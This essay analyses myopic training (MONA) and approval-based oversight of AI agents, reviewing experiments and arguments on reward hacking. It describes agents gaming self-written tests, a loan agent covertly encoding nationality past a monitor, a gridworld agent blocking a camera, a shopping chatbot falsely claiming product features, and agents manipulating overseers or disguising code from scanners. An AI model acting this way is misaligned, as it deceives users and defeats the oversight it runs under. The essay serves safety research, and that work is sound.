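Suppose the purchasing manager oversees 100 decisions in a year, measures savings in thousands of pounds, and makes estimates that are never off by more than 0.5. If he estimates optimal values, the agent finishes at most 2 × 0.5 × 100 = 100, or £100,000, behind the best possible policy. The loss can be that large. Suppose each decision offers a good option worth 1 more than a poor one, and he underrates the good one by 0.5 and overrates the poor one by 0.5. The two options then get the same score, and an agent that always picks the poor one loses 1 on each of the 100 decisions.

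If the overseer instead estimates the value of his own follow-up, the agent is guaranteed to finish ahead of him only if the best available improvement averages more than 1 per decision. At an average of 1.5, it finishes at least 50 ahead. At 0.8, it could finish up to 20 behind if every error does as much harm as possible, but it may not fall behind at all if the errors do less harm.

An ε of 0.5 is a demanding standard, because it applies to the forecast for the whole of the rest of the year. Suppose the manager's forecast for one option is too high by only £50 for each of the 99 decisions still to come. At the start of the year he overrates that option by £4,950, almost ten times the permitted error. (If he makes the same mistake about every option, it cancels out.)

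Ordinary RL has a bound of the same form. If a reward function is wrong by at most ε at each of T steps, its total for any policy is off by at most εT, so the policy it ranks highest falls at most 2εT short of the true best. But here ε is the error in judging a step after it has happened, which is much easier for the overseer than predicting outcomes. Ngo's complaint is about this difference.

Shah's point about mistakes concerns a different kind of error, one that is large but confined to a few situations. Suppose the manager would wrongly approve of editing the savings spreadsheet whenever it is open. A myopic agent learns to edit the spreadsheet when it is open, but gets no extra credit for opening it. If a reward function makes the same mistake, ordinary RL also teaches the agent to open the spreadsheet and to take any earlier steps that make this possible, including steps whose consequences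 the overseer never foresaw. Myopic training doesn't protect against an overseer who wants the wrong outcome and forecasts well, because he approves of every step towards it, as in Ngo's berry example.

Both approval bounds are more informative if ε can vary by state, because the sum includes only the states the agent reaches. Suppose the manager is accurate to within 0.1 on 90 routine decisions, but only to within 4 on 10 decisions about reopened contracts. The agent can then lose at most 2 × (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 4) = 98, nearly the same as with an error of 0.5 on every decision. If the company tested his judgement on his own past contracts, it would measure an error of 0.1 and expect a loss of at most 20.

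The errors also don't average out, because the agent takes the action with the highest score. If ten drafts are equally good and the manager's errors are random, the draft he overrates most wins. If his errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £500, he overrates the winner by about £770 on average. With 1,000 drafts, he overrates it by about £1,620. This does no harm if the drafts are equally good, but if they aren't, a larger number of drafts gives a worse one more chances to win. An overseer's accuracy on a few typical proposals is therefore weak evidence of his accuracy on the proposals that a well-trained agent will bring him.

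### How well people and AI systems forecast results

AI research is a convenient field for measuring how well people predict outcomes, because their predictions can be checked against experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked 25 researchers in natural language processing which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Most of the researchers had published on the topic they were judging. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and the majority verdict was right 48.9 per cent of the time.

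These researchers did no better than chance, so if they had overseen an agent choosing between such ideas, their approval would have given it no information about which to pursue. They also agreed with the majority verdict about 75 per cent of the time, so their errors were partly shared, and adding more experts of the same kind might not have helped much. When the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, its complexity often misled them. An agent trained on their approval would learn to exploit this predictable overestimate.

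The sample was only 45 pairs, so 48.9 per cent means 22 correct verdicts. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raises the score to 60 per cent, or 27 pairs. The comparison is also harder than a purchasing manager's choice between a polite email and a rude one, because ideas that appear together in a published paper tend to be serious rivals.

Wen and colleagues then trained a forecaster by fine-tuning GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and giving it a tool for finding relevant papers. It scored 64.4 per cent on the experts' 45 pairs and 77 per cent on the full test set of 1,585. On 35 unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training, it scored 63.6 per cent. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent, and other leading models of the time did no better than guessing.

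The gain came from the records of past results. Training the same model to reason its way to the answer, using its own correct explanations as examples, left it at 48 per cent. This suggests a partial answer to Ngo, which is that the overseer can learn to predict outcomes from how earlier actions turned out, rather than by unaided thought, and still score new actions before they have any effect. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models, using 11,488 labelled pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Few occupations keep records like that, and in any field they would cover only strategies that people have already tried.

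More recent models forecast fairly well without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, half intended to improve the program's score and half to lower it. They then ran the changes. Five leading models predicted the new score from the task, the existing code and its score, and the proposed change.

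| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Right about better or worse | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is close to what an overseer needs to know. It estimates the gain from following the model's top-ranked idea as a share of the gain from the best idea available, with both gains measured from an average idea. Bansal and colleagues calculate it as the square root of R², assuming normal distributions. A real set of proposals might contain a few bad ideas that look very good, which would lower the share. Still, an overseer that predicted outcomes this well could train an agent to do much better than picking at random. These percentages can't be compared with the human experts' 48.9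 per cent, because the tasks differ. A change meant to make a program worse is often easier to recognise than the weaker of two published methods.

All five models underestimated the changes that turned out to be large. When a change improved the score by 2 units (one unit being the typical spread of results on that task), Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But an agent would select ideas by their forecasts, and the models overestimated the ideas they rated highest. As a rough estimate from the published figures, dividing R² by the slope of the fitted line (0.49 by 0.61 for Opus 5.5) gives 0.8, so an idea that Opus 5.5 expected to gain 1 unit gained about 0.8 on average. For Kimi K3 the figure is about 0.6.

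Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task with tabular data but 0.02 on classifying leaves, so its success on the first would not have shown that it could oversee the second. Longer thinking helped the strongest models but made little difference to the two weakest. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest, which supports letting a myopic overseer deliberate without a time limit. Bansal and colleagues found no signs that models favour their own ideas. Such a bias would be a problem if an AI overseer had to judge an agent built from the same model.

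Each of these experiments takes one change and one training run to settle, so predicting its result doesn't require forecasting what an agent will do next. The manager who approves of reopening a contract has to forecast what the supplier will do, and then how an agent possibly more capable than he is will respond.

An overseer who knows when his forecasts are unreliable can avoid some of the damage by giving low scores to actions whose results he can't predict. Human experts were far better than AI models at judging the reliability of their forecasts in *SciPredict* (2026), a set of 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experts were right about 5 per cent of the time on experiments they considered unpredictable without running them, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about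 20 per cent of the time however confident they were. A human overseer who judged his own forecasts as well as the experts did could limit an agent to decisions where his errors are small, but he would give up the gains available from other decisions. If he relied on those models for his forecasts, he couldn't use their confidence to decide which forecasts to trust.

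## Approval based on predicted outcomes and on observed outcomes

An overseer who forecasts badly could wait to see an action's results before scoring it. Training would still treat each action separately. In one of the MONA experiments, however, basing scores on results brought back the reward hacking that the method is meant to prevent. By contrast, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that a shopping chatbot became more honest when its evaluators saw simulated results before rating it. The two findings are compatible because different things went wrong in the two experiments.

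### Semi-myopia

Under Ngo's semi-myopia, the purchasing manager waits until the agent has finished the whole negotiation, then reviews it and scores each email separately. Training applies each score only to the email it belongs to.

Shah had suggested this himself, in response to the objection that a myopic overseer can't see an action's medium-term consequences. He pointed out that most RL algorithms don't use their rewards until a run is over, so the overseer could wait until then to give scores without changing the algorithm.

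Unlike in ordinary RL, the overseer decides how much credit each action gets. Ordinary RL would reward the early edit to the spreadsheet, but a semi-myopic manager can give it no reward if he realises what the edit did. Seeing the edit alongside the suspicious savings may even help him realise this.

An overseer who waits to see the outcome before scoring the actions that led to it is no better off than with ordinary RL. Ngo considers a series of actions that together mislead the overseer into thinking the final result is excellent. Looking back, the overseer gives all of them high scores, and training reinforces them all, just as ordinary RL would after a high reward at the end. Ngo concludes that defenders of myopic training can't both claim that it removes the incentive for such plans and answer doubts about its usefulness by letting the overseer see the whole run. Shah agreed that an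 overseer worried about manipulation over N actions shouldn't wait until all N have been taken to score them.

Ngo and Shah also used the word "myopic" differently. Semi-myopic training is myopic in that the algorithm never assigns credit across time steps. But the scores depend on the actions' observed outcomes, so they aren't approval in the sense of M(s, a), which the overseer sets in advance. Ngo thinks semi-myopia makes the agent more competitive and the overseer easier to manipulate.

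### Six ways to produce the scores

Farquhar and colleagues describe six options between approval based purely on predicted outcomes and approval based fully on observed ones, in roughly decreasing order of safety. They expect that the more a score depends on what the agent actually achieves, the more measured reward the agent will earn, and the more likely training is to find strategies that people don't understand.

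1. The overseer predicts how he would finish the task himself. This held the agent back in the contract example.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The agent can now learn plans that he couldn't carry out, as long as he can see why each step helps.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to someone better at it, such as a prediction market or a research team. The agent can then learn plans that only they understand, but he has to trust them to tell him about anything he would object to.
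4. The overseer takes over after the action and finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or for real, and scores the action by the reward he gets. He no longer has to predict anything. Training won't teach a reward hack that he would almost never complete, but it can teach the agent to begin one and nudge him into completing it unawares.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer scores the action by the consequences. The agent can learn almost anything that ordinary RL would teach it, including almost any reward hack. The exceptions are hacks that exploit some feature of the real world that the simulator lacks.
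6. The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer repeats the calculations that ordinary RL would make. The result is ordinary RL, with all its capability and no added safety.

Semi-myopia is close to this last option, since the agent actually takes its actions and the overseer sees everything. It is safer only to the extent that the overseer uses his own judgement about which actions deserve credit.

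It may seem odd that predicting how the overseer would finish the task is safer than having him finish it, since both estimate the same action value, Qπ. If the manager could predict the recorded savings perfectly, he would give the spreadsheet edit exactly the score that acting out the rest would give it. Forecasting protects him only if he predicts what he really wants, which is a lower price, or if he fails to foresee that the edit will inflate the record. A manager who predicts the wrong quantity does more harm the better he predicts it. (The guarantee that a one-step agent does at least as well as its overseer is about measured reward, so it covers inflated savings too.)

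Using a prediction market to make the forecast carries the same danger. Traders betting on the recorded savings would notice that the edit raises the recorded figure and would bid the forecast up, but they would have no reason to tell the manager why. He would see only a high forecast and approve the edit.

### Code that had to pass the agent's own tests

Farquhar and colleagues presented their experiments at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each of three settings, they trained agents with ordinary RL and with MONA, and gave both methods the same feedback. Extra information about what the designers wanted therefore could not explain any better behavior by the MONA agents.

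In the coding experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024. It read a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. In the next step it wrote a program. Its reward for the program was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Another copy of the same model graded the tests, giving a test full marks if its input was valid and its output was correct. The grade did not depend on whether the ten tests covered the whole problem.

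Ten copies of one easy test therefore got full marks, and an agent trained with ordinary RL learned to exploit this. After about 500 training steps, when asked for a sorting program, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed all ten tests and avoided the penalty for the eight extra characters that sorting would have needed. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

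The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Its score for the tests didn't include the later reward for the program, so it gained nothing by writing easy tests. Over ten training runs, MONA agents received less measured reward than ordinary RL agents but wrote better programs, judged by thorough tests that neither agent had seen. Both kinds of agent tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced this.

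The transcripts weakly suggest that ordinary RL affected the tests before the scores showed anything wrong. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letters of every word in a string. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary RL agent wrote a reasonable program but tested it only on single words and one empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

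The grades for the tests measured whether the tests were correct, which only weakly predicts whether the final program will be good. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, describes approval more loosely, as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good. That description fits this experiment better than a forecast of outcomes does. The grades didn't teach the MONA agent to write varied tests. It probably did so because Gemini already tended to, and MONA did not discourage it.

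The experiment is also weak evidence on whether an agent can outperform its overseer. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Much of what the MONA agent learned was to overcome this instruction. Without the instruction, ordinary RL still led to reward hacking and MONA still did not, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The grader was the same model without the instruction, so the experiment did not test the agent against a stronger or weaker overseer.

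The MONA agent could still have cheated in the second step by writing a program that recognised the ten test inputs and returned the expected outputs without solving the problem. MONA does nothing to discourage this, because it takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers can usually detect and prevent one-step hacks more easily than longer ones.

### Loan decisions and the return of reward hacking

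The loan experiment studied an agent that hides information from a monitor. The agent first summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then had to accept or reject the application using only its own summary. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read the summary and penalised it by up to 1 for any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

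Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality would be a tempting shortcut. They first marked an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if it didn't, then reversed 30 per cent of these labels at random. Finally they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicts it 100 per cent of the time. A decision that matches the label earns 1, and any other decision earns −1. An agent that uses cash flow alone can average

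0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while an agent that knows the nationality can average 1. The designers wanted the agent that gets 0.4.

Over five training runs, the MONA agents scored about 0.4, while the ordinary RL agents scored much higher. Neither kind of agent alerted the monitor, whose average penalty was below 0.002. To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary RL agents' scores fell sharply, so their summaries must have contained the nationality in a form the monitor missed. The change had no effect on the MONA agents.

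The monitor may have contributed little to this result. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary RL agent still didn't mention nationality openly and conveyed it covertly. The researchers think Gemini was already reluctant to bring up nationality, and that this influenced what it tried during training. The result therefore favors MONA because MONA didn't teach the agent to hide information, not because approval taught the agent to be fair.

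Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A copy of the model, kept frozen during training, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the agent's score for the summary was the reward that decision earned. Optimisation was still limited to one step, and the agent had no reason to cooperate with its future self, since the frozen copy made the decision. But reward hacking returned, because the agent soon learned to write summaries that conveyed the nationality well enough to influence the frozen copy.

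This amounts to having the overseer finish the task, as in the fourth construction, with the frozen model as overseer. AggreVaTe, Ross and Bagnell's imitation-learning algorithm, usually obtains its scores the same way. AggreVaTe gives accurate values for each action, but the loan result shows that accurate values can be unsafe. If the measured reward favours using nationality, a summary that reveals nationality has a high value.

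To test how ordinary RL developed its hidden signal, the researchers gave the trained agents' summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the agents' own. Early in training, the ordinary RL agent did only slightly better than the frozen model, so its summaries must have worked on almost any reader of that kind. The gap later widened because the agent learned to read its own summaries better than the frozen model could. Ordinary RL seems to have begun with a one-step hack and then improved it through cooperation between two steps.

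Farquhar and colleagues advise developers who reward a model for satisfying a monitor not to use full-length RL unless they can tolerate a model that hides its reasoning. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. Even so, they don't recommend MONA for current systems, and advise developers to improve their monitoring first. They think MONA may be necessary, though not sufficient, once people can no longer count on detecting reward hacking in time.

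### How noise and longer horizons change the result

Two-step language-model tasks can't show what happens over longer tasks, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and can push two boxes. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the run ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can deliver both and earn almost twice as much.

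Here the approval was a real forecast. The researchers wrote down the reward they wanted, 1 for the first box and −1 for any other. They worked out the best policy for this reward and used its value in each state as approval. An overseer who could write down the intended reward exactly wouldn't need MONA, because they could train the agent on it directly. But the set-up let the researchers make the forecast worse by known amounts and observe the effect.

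With exact approval, one-step training produced the intended behaviour. As the researchers lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. The more random noise they added to the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating. Sun and colleagues found that longer horizons also made up for poor value estimates in their control tasks, but they didn't measure reward hacking.

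Noisy approval was sometimes worse than no approval. Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval, where errors had a standard deviation of 0.9 and delivering a box was worth 1. Errors this large can make a step towards blocking the camera look like the best one available, so a designer with a very poor forecaster may do better to ignore the forecasts and extend the horizon slightly.

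How far the horizon can safely be extended depends on how hard it is to cheat. In another version of the world, the boxes were partly transparent, and the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned to cheat. In a purchasing office, nobody knows how many steps the shortest reward hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend estimating that number cautiously.

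The MONA paper also tests whether MONA works only because approval steers the agent away from ever trying the hack. The experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA and exact approval. The agent stopped blocking the camera in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, and that its benefit doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the hack.

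### Approval from a learned model

An exact forecast won't be available outside a toy world, so the next thing to try is a forecast learned from data. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in March 2026 in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He first examined the data the DeepMind team had released from its training runs, without repeating those runs. He then trained new agents using two simple classifiers. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating. The agent's score was the difference between the two estimates.

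| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (DeepMind's data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (DeepMind's data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it rarely did anything useful, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low success rate may reflect the short training as much as the quality of the approval. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have learned to cheat. Most of his results come from a single run. His paper is an unreviewed pilot by one author, who had AI systems write and run part of the code, and it is too small to show whether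 learned approval is safe.

Heath's method also depends on knowing which past runs involved cheating, since one of the classifiers must learn to recognise cheating. In a grid with two boxes, a program can label the runs. But MONA is meant for tasks where the overseer can't tell, even afterwards, that the agent has cheated, so the labels would be missing or wrong.

### When seeing the outcome makes the agent more honest

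*RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), by Liang and colleagues, studies a chatbot that advises customers in an online shop. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and can choose between three models, or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see a table of each model's features, so the customer has to ask. In the usual training, the customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. The chatbot can raise that rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

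In hindsight training, the customer decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates the result, such as the customer finding out that the television lacks 8K. The customer gives a rating only after seeing this result. The same model played the customers during training. The researchers also calculated the true value of each purchase, which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an item that failed the customer's requirement, and up to 1 for a suitable item, depending on whether a cheaper one would have done.

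| Measure | Rated before the outcome | Rated after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true value of purchases | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Human customers: satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Human customers: satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Human customers: true value of purchases | −0.16 | 0.43 |
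| Human customers: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The column headings show how the chatbot was trained. The human study had 200 participants and used a different chatbot model from the one in the first two rows. Satisfaction was about the same for both chatbots before participants knew what they had bought. Once they found out, satisfaction fell by more than one point among those who had used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

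More thorough optimisation made the immediate ratings more misleading. The figure of −0.71 comes from PPO, which keeps generating new answers and learning from their scores. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, the figure was −0.51. With hindsight ratings, both methods reached 0.18.

Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two expected values:

- rating before the outcome: E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation
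- rating after the outcome: E[U(s)], with s drawn from a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation

Here s is the true state of affairs, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and U(s) is how well things turn out for the customer. Suppose U(s) is 1 if the television is suitable and −1 if it isn't, and the chatbot's false claim makes the customer 90 per cent sure that it is suitable. The customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gives a good rating. The simulation returns −1 because it uses the features table, which shows no 8K resolution and which the chatbot can't change.

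The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Replacing the large model that simulated the outcomes with the small one underlying the chatbot reduced the true value of purchases only from 0.18 to 0.12. The smaller model's mistakes made the feedback worse, but the chatbot couldn't influence them in its favour.

The evaluator also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if he sees N steps of the outcome, a comparison between two policies can be wrong by at most

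γᴺ⁺¹ · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward possible in one step. With daily steps and a γ of 0.99, this limit is 65R after six weeks and doesn't fall below R for about 15 months. It is a worst case, in which the policies differ as much as possible on every later day. A customer who needs to know whether a television has 8K resolution finds out at once, but the quality of a supplier may take longer to emerge.

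### Why both findings can hold

The shopping experiment and the loan variant used similar feedback. A simulated customer finished the agent's task in the shopping experiment, a frozen model finished it in the loan variant, and the result determined the agent's score in both. But scoring the agent on the result made the shopping chatbot more honest, while it made the loan agent cheat.

The difference lies in what the final score measured. The loan agent was rewarded for matching labels that the researchers had deliberately tied to nationality, so steering the frozen model towards those labels raised its reward. The chatbot's score depended on whether the customer got a suitable television, and it fell if the chatbot steered the customer towards an unsuitable one. Observed outcomes are a good basis for approval when the score measures what people want and the agent can't tamper with the measurement.

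Forecasting failed in the shop because the customers knew little beyond what the chatbot told them. An overseer with access to the features table could have caught the false claim before anyone bought anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hindsight would beat a well-informed forecast.

One-step training wouldn't have helped the customers either, because the chatbot makes the false claim and receives the high rating for it within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't prevent hacks of this kind. They would keep approval based on forecasts and address one-step deception by other means, such as giving the overseer better tools for checking the agent's claims. They argue that this will be safer than hindsight for systems far more capable than people. Their loan result supports the part about hindsight, but they haven't tested forecast-based approval combined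 with these other measures.

The purchasing manager faces both problems. If the agent exaggerates a supplier's reliability, a manager who scores the email that morning may believe the claim, while one who waits will see the late deliveries. If the agent edits the spreadsheet, the manager who waits will be fooled. He could train a forecaster on the results of past contracts and use it to score new emails before their outcomes are known. But if the past results include inflated savings, the forecaster will learn to predict them and will give high scores to the edits that produce them.

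## Manipulation of the overseer by the agent's outputs

An overseer who never waits for results still has to read the agent's drafts, explanations and reports, and any of these can distort his judgement. The purchasing agent might attach a note to a draft email, falsely claiming that the supplier is desperate for business. If the manager believes the note, he immediately overrates the draft. Or the agent might send cheerful progress reports for a month, until he stops checking its figures, and then propose an overpriced contract.

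Farquhar and colleagues would call the note single-step reward hacking, because one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. The month of reports fits this description if the manager would have rejected the contract without them. Myopic training aims to remove the incentive for plans like this, but it leaves the incentive for false notes. Ngo argued in 2020 that the incentive for such plans returns once the overseer forecasts well enough to train a useful agent.

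### What Theorem 3.1 rules out

The formal case for MONA uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. One node represents the agent's decision, others represent utilities (the quantities training is meant to increase), and the rest describe the world. An agent has a control incentive over a node X if it could get more utility by controlling X directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility.

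For ordinary RL, the chains look like this:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the action at step i, sᵢ is the situation it produces, and rⱼ is the reward at step j. Every reward from step i onwards counts as a utility, so these chains pass through every later situation. Under MONA, only two chains end in a utility:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ

With either training method, today's action affects later situations. For example, a cheerful report today makes the manager less careful next month. But under MONA, next month's reward is not one of the utilities for today's action and does not affect any of them. The agent therefore has a control incentive only over sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ (Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper), while an ordinary RL agent has one over every situation and reward up to the end of the task.

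The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, rᴬᵢ. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem does not protect against the false note about the supplier.

It also depends on approval not drawing on later events. If the manager waits for the contract before he scores the reports, the diagram gains an arrow from the later situation to the earlier approval:

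aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → rᴬᵢ

The agent then has an incentive to influence the later situation again, as in the loan experiment when approval came from a frozen model's decision.

Finally, the theorem describes what training rewards, so an agent may still carry out a multi-step hack if each step wins approval for its own reasons. For example, managers like cheerful reports, so one-step training could reinforce each report separately. After a month of them, the manager might check less and give a good score to a contract he would once have rejected, even though nothing in the training favoured the combination. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent can find the set-up for a hack "by accident", so they can't prove that myopic training rules out any particular class of hacks. They think this is much less dangerous than a search for such hacks, because plans that look good over the long term but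 aren't are hard to find by luck.

### Manipulation within a single step

Sycophancy is a familiar form of one-step manipulation, in which a chatbot tells users what they already believe because they rate such answers more highly. MONA can't prevent this, just as it couldn't have prevented the shopping chatbot's false claims. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer scores it can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

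The purchasing manager had never thought of a two-year offer, and a short explanation might persuade him that it is worth 10. He will mark down good ideas that he doesn't understand if the agent doesn't explain them, but allowing explanations means that he will sometimes approve of bad ideas that are explained well. This trade-off is awkward for anyone who hopes that the agent will outperform its overseer.

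Lindner still thinks it is worth reducing the problem to single steps. In his interview with Filan about MONA, he argues that an agent has far fewer ways to trick an overseer in one step than in ten. Over a long run, the agent can also take a series of steps that each look slightly odd but not terrible, and end up in situations that nobody understands. People may then trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding. Lindner expects multi-step reward hacking to be more severe in future systems and much harder to fix.

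In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained to make a profit discovers that it can do so by sending malicious code, but a scanner on outgoing messages catches it. Under ordinary RL, the agent might learn to disguise the code because doing so leads to profit later. A MONA agent has no such incentive, because the disguised code looks no better to the overseer as a step towards legitimate profit. This assumes that the scanner's result doesn't affect the score for sending the message. If it does, a one-step agent can also learn to evade the scanner, because doing so raises its immediate score.

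Lindner's defence also assumes that the first step of a hack will usually look worse than honest work. He suspects that the grader in the coding experiment scored thorough tests slightly higher, although it wasn't told to, and that this is why the MONA agent didn't write easy ones. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Filan points out that if a grader scores easy and thorough tests equally, one-step training doesn't discourage the easy ones. The agent's behaviour then depends on what it happened to try first.

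Lindner accepts that a superhuman system could make a bad plan look good, but says that training gives it no incentive to. By Theorem 3.1, this is only partly right. The agent has an incentive to make its current action look good, whatever that action is, but it has no reason to choose the first step of a hack over another action that it could present equally well. An agent that is very good at presentation can make almost anything look acceptable, so the overseer's mild suspicion of odd-looking steps gives less protection as the agent improves.

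### Ngo's argument that forecasting brings the plans back

Ngo separates manipulating people from tampering with the code that runs the training. He thinks an agent is very unlikely to discover such tampering by random exploration if developers take basic precautions, so an agent that does it probably already intended to. But an agent can learn manipulation gradually, because flattering its overseer slightly gets it a slightly better score, and training reinforces the flattery. Ngo finds this a fairly persuasive worry about ordinary RL, but he leans towards thinking it applies just as much to any myopic agent good enough to compete.

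The following is a reconstruction of his reasoning. Only the first premise stays close to his wording.

1. To compete on long tasks, a myopic agent needs an overseer who can accurately predict how well its actions serve long-term goals.
2. The worth of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the overseer must predict the agent's later outputs and their effects.
3. If those outputs would manipulate someone who read them, a prediction detailed enough to be useful will manipulate the overseer in much the same way.
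4. He will then give more approval to the early actions that lead to such outputs, and training will reinforce the plan behind them.

His example is an agent that writes bestselling novels. The designers let it submit only one paragraph at a time, assuming that it can't manipulate anyone in a single paragraph. The agent plans a sequence of N paragraphs that make a good novel and also contain propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer reads the opening paragraph and predicts the other N − 1 to judge how promising the opening is, so he takes in the propaganda. It influences him to score the opening slightly higher, and training then strengthens the agent's tendency to make plans that manipulate him.

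Some invented numbers make it clearer what the argument needs. Suppose the overseer rates novels from 0 to 100. By the standards he holds before the agent starts, an honest thriller deserves 70 and the propaganda novel deserves 60. Reading the whole propaganda novel would change his mind and raise its rating to 80. Under ordinary RL he reads the finished books, and the propaganda wins by 80 to 70. Now suppose that he only forecasts the books, and that his forecast has a share q of the effect that reading would have. He rates the propaganda novel's opening at

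60 + 20q

which exceeds 70 when q is more than a half. An overseer who can imagine the rest of the book almost word for word has a q close to 1, and one-step training then gives him the same result as ordinary RL.

The overseer might predict that the book will contain propaganda without predicting the propaganda itself. Ngo asks how the overseer would then know that the propaganda doesn't help the book sell. To find out, the overseer would have to study its effect on readers. The overseer also can't penalise whatever would manipulate him, because Ngo assumes that the overseer can't tell in advance what would. If he could, he could also penalise it under ordinary RL, and myopic training would bring no advantage.

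Ngo's argument and Theorem 3.1 don't contradict each other. The theorem removes the agent's incentive over what actually happens later, but the overseer's forecast, F, exists in the present:

aᵢ → sᵢ → F → rᴬᵢ

The agent's action affects the forecast, and the forecast affects the approval, so the agent has a control incentive over the forecast. If F contains an accurate copy of the later outputs, influencing that copy works nearly as well as influencing the outputs themselves. The theorem doesn't limit how much of the future an overseer may consider when making his present judgement.

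Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the argument doesn't apply to an agent trained to imitate its overseer, because such an agent isn't scored on the consequences of its actions.

### Whether a useful forecast has to be a manipulative one

The third premise is the weakest. Ngo considers the possibility that the overseer's forecasts are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, and answers that such an overseer can't reward any plan that depends on similar details. To approve of making a particular bolt for a rocket, for example, the overseer has to predict months ahead that the rocket will need it. Comparing novels with rockets, Ngo thinks engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does, so forecasts good enough for building a rocket would probably be good enough to manipulate someone. He considers it unlikely but possible that some level of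 detail would be enough for the rocket but not for manipulation.

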